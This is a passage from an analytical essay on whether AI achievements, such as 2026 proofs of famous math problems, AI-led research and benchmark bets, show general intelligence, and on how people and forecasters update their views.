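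*Dumbo Could Already Fly*, a sceptical essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 to find the counterexample that OpenAI had announced in May 2026. If a publicly available model could already do this, the announcement was weaker evidence of a jump in ability. The essay adds that outsiders don't know how often OpenAI rewrote the prompt, or whether it had specialised its internal model. However, Ma knew that a counterexample existed, which makes a search much easier. His success also suggests that people had been underestimating ChatGPT 5.5.

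That summer, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each of which had seen no progress on its main result for at least a decade, and put the cost of each solution at less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. At the 3% success rate of Epoch AI's run, ten solutions would take about 340 attempts and cost up to $680,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. The models and problems were different, so the number of failures may be far smaller, but we can't work it out from the ten successes alone.

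In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Monitor.hr's *Napokon računalo koje*, a Croatian news brief, reports solutions to 372 open problems, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions 706 significant results. According to Monitor.hr, OpenAI prepared the release with independent experts, and the average result took about three hours of reasoning. The release included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

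The release is strong evidence that AI can now produce new proofs in large numbers. But the hundreds of solutions don't count as separate signs of general intelligence, because they may share an explanation, such as skill at finding checkable proofs, as in the example with five tests. The release would meet Benson-Tilsen's expectation about concepts only if it also contained many new ideas that mathematicians went on to use, and two months is too short to find out.

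### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The best mathematicians have tried to solve the famous problems, so those didn't stay open for lack of attention. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven and offered $1 million for each solution. The Week's *Proof*, a digest of press commentary, reports that the mathematician Alain Connes described them at the time as "totally inaccessible to computers".

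One of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite within a finite time, which is called a "blowup". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which appeared on 8 September, presents an AI-generated proof that blowups can happen. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it largely autonomously for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

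In OpenAI's proof, an outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The prize rules allow such a force, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, but the proof left open what happens without one. Three days later, the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a blowup with no outside force. Nobody else can fully check their claim until they release a missing file of numerical data.

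Quanta Magazine reported OpenAI's result under the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but checking the result has been awkward. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. Anyone who wants to know what ideas the solution needed therefore has to be careful about which version they read.

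Whether the agents did this on their own is also in dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using AI models to work on the same problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before it sent the successful prompt. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release.

If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have started with a hint about the method, and choosing the method may be the step that takes the most insight. If OpenAI is right, this result comes closest to the science that Benson-Tilsen didn't expect AI to do alone. People chose the problem and set up the agents, but a supervisor does as much for a doctoral student. Experts will have to study the proof to decide whether it is insightful.

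Sophia Chen complained in Wired that OpenAI had used "brute force", according to The Week. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. If the proof came mostly from brute force, it would resemble Deep Blue's victories, and we should lower our estimate of how much general intelligence the problem required.

But chess programs can examine a large share of the possible moves, and nobody can do that with proofs. Suppose a proof required only 20 choices, with ten options for each. If every agent tried one combination per second for 88 hours, together they would cover about one in 30 billion of the combinations. The agents must have had a good sense of what was worth trying. It is unclear how far that sense extends beyond problems like this one.

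OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It said its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. OpenAI also claimed to have disproved a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. It released the model's output for both results. The third is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind modern physics and the subject of another of the seven prize problems. A committee of five physicists is withholding the proof until they are convinced that it's correct, so it can't yet be used as evidence about what AI can do.

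### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the true count stays as close to this estimate as possible. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution needs either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Tao was estimating in advance what the task requires, and he later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

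On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released it only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the code, but people still have to check that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematics library certified both points the next day. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that by the end of the month another team had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and called it correct.

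The result is therefore about as certain as a computer can make it, although nobody has read the full argument. It remains unclear how much of the proof is new. Alpöge calls it a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics.

Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on how many points have a certain property. A polynomial whose highest power is 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a zero that repeats ten times as ten. If you can construct such a polynomial with a tenfold zero at every point that has the property, at most ten points have it.

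Mathematicians use calculus to detect repeated zeros. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that this technique doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge needed a substitute. Starting from a simplified case, he and Claude arrived at a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which stands in for one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge writes that Claude made tens of equally striking contributions and "far outpaced" him near the end.

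By this account, the proof largely combines two existing tools, Stepanov's argument and theta lifts, and the surprise was that someone could join them. Tao had allowed for a new connection of this kind, so the proof doesn't show that he overestimated the problem. It also doesn't yet contradict Benson-Tilsen's expectation about concepts, though that could change, because Alpöge describes one idea in the simplified case as "new and shocking". According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and too rough to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

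Claude shares credit for the proof with Alpöge, who had wanted to work on the problem since he was a student and who chose the approach. According to the Hindustan Times article *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, many mathematicians see the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could have found alone.

A success by a system known to be general is no evidence about what the task requires, and a team that includes Alpöge is certainly general. The proof therefore doesn't show that the Riemann hypothesis needed less general intelligence than people thought. Showing that would require a similar proof from a model working without expert guidance, and evidence that the model isn't general.

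The problem may also have been easier than its reputation suggested. Alessandro Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Datta reports that the draft still has gaps, but if Masullo can fill them, people had the means to solve the problem sooner than almost anyone expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, saw the proof as cause for alarm and wrote that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that has to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing machinery. Bostrom needed an example of a very hard problem, and his story doesn't depend on what a proof would require. A problem chosen as a warning sign because it is famous can turn out to need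 less general intelligence than expected, as chess did.

Understanding AI also considers the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This possibility applies the missing update argument to mathematics as a whole. The proof fits both this reading and Yudkowsky's. To choose between them, we need to know how the same models do at very different work.

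### An enzyme, and learning from less

There is less evidence from other sciences. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Claude did not do the science alone on either account, since Anthropic itself says only that Claude helped. If the Copenhagen group's findings already contained the main idea, Claude at most recombined them. If Claude noticed something the group had missed, it had a real insight into other people's data, as many human scientists do. An outsider could settle this by comparing what the group told Claude with what Claude wrote back.

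None of these results bears on Benson-Tilsen's expectation about training data. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A 300th of that is 50 billion tokens, still hundreds of times as much text as entrants in the BabyLM Challenge are allowed to use. Nobody seems to have announced a system that matches a leading model after training on so little text. Benson-Tilsen has said a 20-fold reduction wouldn't surprise him much, because a lot of the text in training sets is worthless and methods keep improving.

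A reader suggested a test that would combine Benson-Tilsen's expectations about concepts and data. An AI that had never seen any human mathematics would have to solve more than 95% of olympiad problems, starting from the basic axioms. Benson-Tilsen said this would be "really crazy to see", since the system would probably have to invent interesting concepts. The systems that won gold medals and solved open problems had all learned from human mathematics, so their success doesn't show whether an AI could pass this test.

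### Engineering and judgment in AI research

Demski has argued that speeding up AI research may take little creativity. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving AI agents the questions that human researchers had worked on in two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

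Doing the engineering for a research project therefore doesn't require the ability to produce research that experts accept. When a person writes and runs all the code for a study, we assume she can also tell whether the study answers its question, and that inference failed here. But two projects are a small sample. We would also need to know how often the same researchers would reject a capable student's work, since people may be hard to please when someone else answers their question.

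In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The figure would be inflated if the models overrate their own part in a project. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in looking advanced, though it has warned about the dangers of rapid progress.

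If the 26% were accurate and stood for working time, and Claude's part took no time at all, the company would get through its research about 35% faster, because the other 74% would take as long as before. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore wouldn't make research 26 times as fast.

Benson-Tilsen uses a similar calculation for a computer program in which one part takes 50% of the running time and two others take 25% each. Cutting the largest part to 1% makes the program almost twice as fast, but cutting it further to 0.1% gains almost nothing. He therefore wants to know whether AI helps more and more with every aspect of research, including finding new ideas.

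In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, software scores each new version, and the best versions go on to the next round. AlphaEvolve sped up some calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23%, but this reduced total training time by only 1%. It also found a way to multiply certain matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications than any earlier method. Both problems suit AlphaEvolve because a computer can score every attempt, so nobody has to judge whether an idea is promising.

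The bottleneck can move, which weakens the bottleneck argument. By Anthropic's measure, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it within six months. That share could keep growing quickly if the remaining work is similar to what Claude already does, but growth should slow well before 100% if the remaining work mainly requires judgment and new ideas.

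### Passing the tests without taking the jobs

Language models have changed programming more than any other paid work. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A bottleneck could explain the difference. Suppose writing code used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest went to deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to approve it. If AI made writing code 2.8 times as fast, a release would take 77% as long as before, and developers could publish 30% more. The 36% is only the value that fits these numbers, and the 2.8 corresponds to the largest increase in the study, 180%.

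Some of this other work is just waiting, which doesn't require general intelligence. But the study shows why the amount of code is a poor measure of the value of a programmer's work. The late-2024 Second Thoughts essay *AI is Racing Forward* made the same point about a report that AI was writing 25% of Google's new code. It presumed that this code was mostly routine and worth much less than 25% of what the engineers contributed.

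In late 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, defended raising his standard for AGI. He had once thought that abilities such as reasoning and learning from a few examples would be enough. Models acquired them but still didn't replace most office workers, so Patel concluded that there was more to intelligence and to work than he had realised.

Patel's argument resembles the AI effect, but he had a reason besides the machines' success. He had expected AGI to affect office work, and the systems that passed his tests didn't have the effect he expected. He takes this as evidence that the systems weren't general, and concludes that passing his tests takes less generality than he had thought.

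His argument assumes that a general system would have replaced many office workers by then. One reply is that businesses adopt new technology slowly. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and their way of working. *AI is Racing Forward* estimates that even if nobody developed another model, people would need a decade to find all the uses for the ones that existed in 2024. If adoption is that slow, we would have seen little effect on office jobs by late 2025 whether or not the models were general.

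Patel answered that a truly humanlike AI would spread faster than this. Companies hire strangers all the time without being sure how good they'll be. An AI worker could read all of a company's documents within minutes, and a company could copy one that had already learned the job. This is a good answer to the comparison with electric motors, since a system that could do a person's job wouldn't require a new building. It's less convincing where the obstacle is legal responsibility or access to private information, because a company may trust a person with things it won't yet trust to software.

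A comment under *AI is Racing Forward* illustrates the problem of access. The essay listed tasks that nobody could yet give to an AI, such as managing a room full of eight-year-olds or troubleshooting a badly performing team. The commenter replied that an AI with access to the team's emails and chat history would probably do fine, perhaps better than an average manager. The commenter hadn't tried this, but a company could test it by giving a model all the information and authority of a manager. If the team still got no better, Patel would have much stronger evidence that something is missing.

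The essay compares AI to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything else, though it has never faced an opponent or had a teammate. AI's successes in mathematics fit this comparison fairly well, because a computer can check a proof and the problem doesn't change while the solver works on it. A manager, by contrast, has to deal with people who react to what she does, and she may not find out for months whether she was right.

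### Large effects from narrow systems

Many valuable tasks may not need more generality than AI had in 2025, even if Patel is right that office work as a whole does. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* describes it as one of the few AI models that have transformed science. AlphaFold can't write an essay or plan a project, so its success is clear evidence that predicting protein shapes doesn't require general intelligence.

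Few such systems exist because they need unusual data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. The article contrasts this with language models, which learn from text that people wrote after gaining the knowledge in other ways. A narrow system can have a huge effect on a field that has plenty of good measurements and a clear way to score predictions, but many fields have neither.

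Language models can also have large effects through work that takes little insight. *AI is Racing Forward* mentions a project that used AI to find all the illegal racial restrictions in one county's property records. The AI went through 84 million pages in a few days, which would take a person reading one page a minute about 700 working years. Anyone who can read could check a single page, but nobody would have paid for the whole search, so this kind of success creates new work for AI without replacing a worker.

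Narrow systems could still eliminate a lot of jobs. Suppose a job consists of 20 equally long tasks, and AI can do 19 of them without general intelligence. It can't completely replace any one worker, but an employer with 20 such workers could have one of them do the remaining task for all 20 and dismiss the other 19. The employer might also keep them all and produce far more, if customers wanted it. The outcome depends on demand as well as on what AI can do, so the number of jobs lost would not be a reliable measure of how general the AI is.

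## How people and forecasters update in practice

Benson-Tilsen gave no data for his impression that people miss the second update, and nobody seems to have tested the claim directly. But several experiments show what people infer from an AI's right and wrong answers, and public bets and forecasts show how some people changed their minds as AI improved.

### What people infer from an AI's answers

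A year before the orbit experiment, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked paid online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each participant how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

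For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates at all. When they did, a trained program could partly predict the revisions. It predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change what people expect in arithmetic, and that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). So people generalise from one success to questions that seem related, rather than inferring general intelligence.

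Questions that seem related to a person may not be related for the model. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team, then failed an almost identical question. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would answer the second correctly.

Vafa and colleagues also estimated how much harm such errors could do when someone uses a model only if she is sure enough that it will be right. At a 50% confidence threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models tested, scoring 0.569. At 99%, relying on a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as passing up a right one, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The best score was 0.392, from a far smaller model called Alpaca. A more capable model can be riskier to use because people who see it succeed trust it with more. But the gap at 99% is small,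 and the expectations came from the trained program, not from people using the models for real work.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, come closer to the missing update. They suggest that people judge how hard a task is for an AI partly by how hard it is for people:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly someone projects human difficulty onto the machine. The observer in this model treats the perceived difficulty as known and revises only her opinion of the AI's ability, like the earlier observer who was certain about the task.

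To test this, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. But it got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, including those that people found easy.

They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. As the problems got harder for people, predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person. The participants allowed for some difference between people and machines, but not enough. Their expectations also rose more after a success on a hard problem than after one on an easy problem, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem.

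This looks like a missing update, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had changed their minds about how much general intelligence the problem requires. Someone who raised her opinion of ChatGPT a little and lowered her estimate of that requirement a little could have given similar answers.

A second experiment gave its 117 participants more chance to learn. Each assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and found out each time whether the chosen solver had succeeded. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each colour.

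| Final decision | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do blue, AI does green | 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 13.2 |
| People do everything | 10.1 |

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% chose the best division. When it was presented as a "black box", 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best division. Part of the projection therefore seems to come from how companies present AI. In this experiment, giving the AI everything lost participants only about one right answer in 14, whereas refusing to use it at all would have lost them more than four.

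People can also underrate an AI for the same reason. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They illustrate the design with someone asking which brand of car seat to buy. Explaining where in the car to install the seat is a more humanlike mistake than recommending a brand of baby food, though neither answer helps. Of those who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike kind. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or roughly six people and 15. Dewey was usually right, so a strange mistake was poor evidence that it was generally bad.

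An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. That seems to conflict with the finding that most answers change nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see some abilities, such as mathematics and physics, as closely related and others, such as mathematics and literature, as separate. Someone who thinks this way will generalise too much between abilities they see as related and hardly at all between those they see as separate.

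Together these experiments give fairly good evidence that people infer an AI's ability from its performance, and that this inference misleads them. But all the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and people who have used chatbots daily since then may have learned from the chatbots' strange mistakes.

### Do people lower the requirement too readily?

The psychologists Santoro and Monin found in 2023 that news about AI can change what people value in themselves. They first divided 20 human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as using logic, and those that seem distinctively human, such as having a personality. In the main experiment, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more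 essential to being human.

"The AI Effect" (Santoro and Monin, 2023) found that people who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This differs from the older "AI effect", the habit of denying that a task takes intelligence once a machine can do it. Someone may decide that morality matters more to being human without changing her mind about how much intelligence logic takes. But the experiment suggests a motive for moving the standard for intelligence, since people may want to keep something that machines lack.

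Progress in AI may not always make people raise the standard. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI agents seem to have social and emotional abilities, people come to see human employees as less human and treat them worse. When the agents had abilities that no human has, people again saw a contrast between humans and machines.

A direct test of the missing update would ask people how general a system is and how much generality a task requires, before and after they learn that the system has done the task. Some participants would also learn that a tiny program had done it. If Benson-Tilsen is right, most people would raise their estimate of the system's generality but wouldn't change their estimate of what the task requires unless they heard about the tiny program. If the critics who complain of shifting standards are right, people would lower their estimate of what the task requires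 even when the machine's success was their only reason to.

### A bet that made the update visible

Matthew Barnett made the missing update in public, with money at stake. In April 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu were responding to a post that gave a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen:

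- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects.
- A laboratory trains a single model with a specified, enormous amount of computation, or on hardware worth $1 billion.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest problems on APPS, a programming benchmark.
- AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
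- A robot reliably loads and empties a dishwasher at about human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for the period up to 2026, and 3 to 1 in their favour for the period up to 2030. Barnett thought he would probably lose the second bet, but he was risking $500 to win $1,500, so it was worth taking if his chance of winning was above 25%. A bet shows whether someone thinks an outcome is more or less likely than the odds imply, but it can be a poor guide to which outcome they expect.

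Within months, a Google model solved about half of MATH, up from a previous best of 6.9%. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. But his main conclusion was that the dataset "turned out to be surprisingly easy", not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. His forecast for AGI moved up by only a few years.

The bet helps show whether he was making excuses, because it recorded his earlier opinion. He had listed MATH among tasks that should be very easy for any system only a few steps from AGI, so he couldn't later claim that he had never thought much of it. He also had evidence besides the model's success. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems, and when he downloaded them, he found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. Wolfram Alpha, a calculating program with no general intelligence, could do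 some of them. Anyone could have checked this before the Google model existed.

Barnett's revision was weaker in one respect. A reader offered to replace MATH with something that better captured what Barnett had thought it measured, but he declined because he didn't know of another good dataset. If someone lowers his estimate of the intelligence one task requires but doesn't name a task that would be harder to dismiss, we can't tell whether he would accept any success as evidence of generality. The same reader thought Barnett should have become more impressed with existing models. The old record came from GPT-2, so newer models might already have been able to do much of MATH without anyone having tried.

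The same checks apply to the charge that creativity is a "god of the gaps", and to Patel's higher standard for AGI. A revision deserves more trust if the person had already said what the task required, if a narrow solver or a related failure supports the change, and if the person names the next test before anyone passes it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, named his tests in advance when he drafted a $100,000 bet in June 2022 (Marcus, 2022). He listed five conditions and said that AI would have to meet at least three before anyone could really call it AGI. Requiring three protects him if one test turns out to be easier than it looks, but less so if several are easy for the same reason.

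That happened to Barnett, who found fault with his estimate for almost every condition in a later retrospective. He noted that guessing alone gets 25% on MMLU, that code could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and that he had perhaps relied on an exaggerated account of how hard olympiad gold was. Another commenter pointed out that average people score only about 35% on MMLU, but the commenter was inferring difficulty for AI from difficulty for people, as in the experiments on projection. Barnett's point about guessing is weaker than he thought, because someone who guesses whenever she doesn't know must still know the answers to 73% of the questions to score 80%.

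Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline. A commenter later observed that all the benchmark and mathematics conditions had been met, while the two "real world" ones had not. This fits Benson-Tilsen's view that developers make the fastest progress on tasks that are quick and easy to score, but it doesn't show that the remaining tasks require more general intelligence. Loading a dishwasher takes dexterity and good vision, and driving 100,000 miles without a serious mistake takes extreme reliability. A system might lack these for reasons unrelated to generality.

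### Why Barnett's forecast moved

In December 2022, Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he expected AI to transform the economy much sooner than he had thought. He defined this as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, and put his median at about 2047. In a later comment on the bet, he wrote that his median for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years if AGI only meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life.

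The second forecast moved by 23 years, though it should hardly have moved if he had only lowered his opinion of the tests. One reason was that he had also changed his mind about language models. He had expected them to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake ruins the rest, but using ChatGPT persuaded him that this was a much weaker barrier. He said the change in his view reflected his earlier ignorance more than any major new ability.

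But *Updating my AI timelines* also gives reasons that have little to do with any AI success. He had built a forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037. He had underestimated how quickly companies might spend more on training, and had thought more about AI speeding up its own development. He had also noticed almost everyone else moving towards earlier dates. And he now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of 20, which alone could explain much of the change. Someone who saw only the two medians might have concluded that ChatGPT had moved his forecast by 23 years.

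### A median that moved the wrong way

On the forecasting site Metaculus, a user called Anthony opened a question in January 2020 about when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive. One unified system must pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot competition;
- a test on Winograd schemas;
- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with a score in the top quarter, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
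- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which it must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2027. By the end of August, it was 19 April 2027. It returned to October 2027 within two months, and by 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028. Benchmark scores rose quickly over the same period, so it may look as though forecasters had decided that the benchmarks required little general intelligence and that real generality was further away.

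However, the question asks when a system will pass particular tests, regardless of how much general intelligence they require. Someone who decides that the tests require less than she thought should expect a system to pass them sooner, because a narrower system might be able to. Making the missing update would therefore move this median earlier.

We would also expect much of the delay simply because time passed. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027, and 75% before 5 June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026, when the question was still unresolved. A forecaster who learned nothing else would remove that 36% and take the median of the rest, which is around the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so by this comparison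 the forecasters had become more optimistic. The calculation is rough, and different people may have been forecasting by then.

The date also depends on the question's wording. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game was left. But he credited the other three tests to three different models (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), and the question requires one system to pass all four. It may also be impossible to show that a model saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training. In a related prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet on No because of the Atari game and the requirement that a single system pass every test.

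Forecasters also disagree about which condition is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is hardest because it is the only condition in which someone actively tries to make the system fail. If that is right, GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations may not count. If nobody runs a formal contest or trains a leading model on a 1984 video game, the question could stay open long after a system could have passed.

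Metaculus lets users vote on the factors behind a forecast, but the votes helped little. In the October 2025 copy, one of the most popular factors, with 22 votes, was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, while serious suggestions about chips and electricity had no votes.

### What a forecast can show about its reasons

Experts seem to have been too cautious in forecasting AI's results on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its survey that spring, the expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

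These experts could be wrong about the benchmarks but still right about AGI, if the benchmarks require less general intelligence than the experts assumed. But if they underestimated the systems themselves, 2050 is probably too late as well. We can't tell from the two forecasts which mistake they made. Forecasts of real work would help, because if experts also turn out to have underestimated how quickly AI takes over long, unfamiliar jobs, their mistake is more likely to be about the systems.

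Some forecasters now avoid benchmarks altogether. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The bet favours his side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, ignoring how much a dollar would be worth in that boom. Growth of 15% would be hard to dismiss as an easy test. But Moll's side could win because of regulation or slow adoption even if general AI exists, so the result wouldn't settle how general the AI was.

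To learn why forecasters update as they do, we'd need to ask them in advance how an AI's success at a task would change their forecasts. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the first observer could say before the test that a success would raise her AGI forecast to 21%, while the second, who took it for granted that the task required general intelligence, would say 27%. If the AI then succeeded and he moved only to 21%, with no other news, he would have to explain what he had learned about the task since making his forecast.
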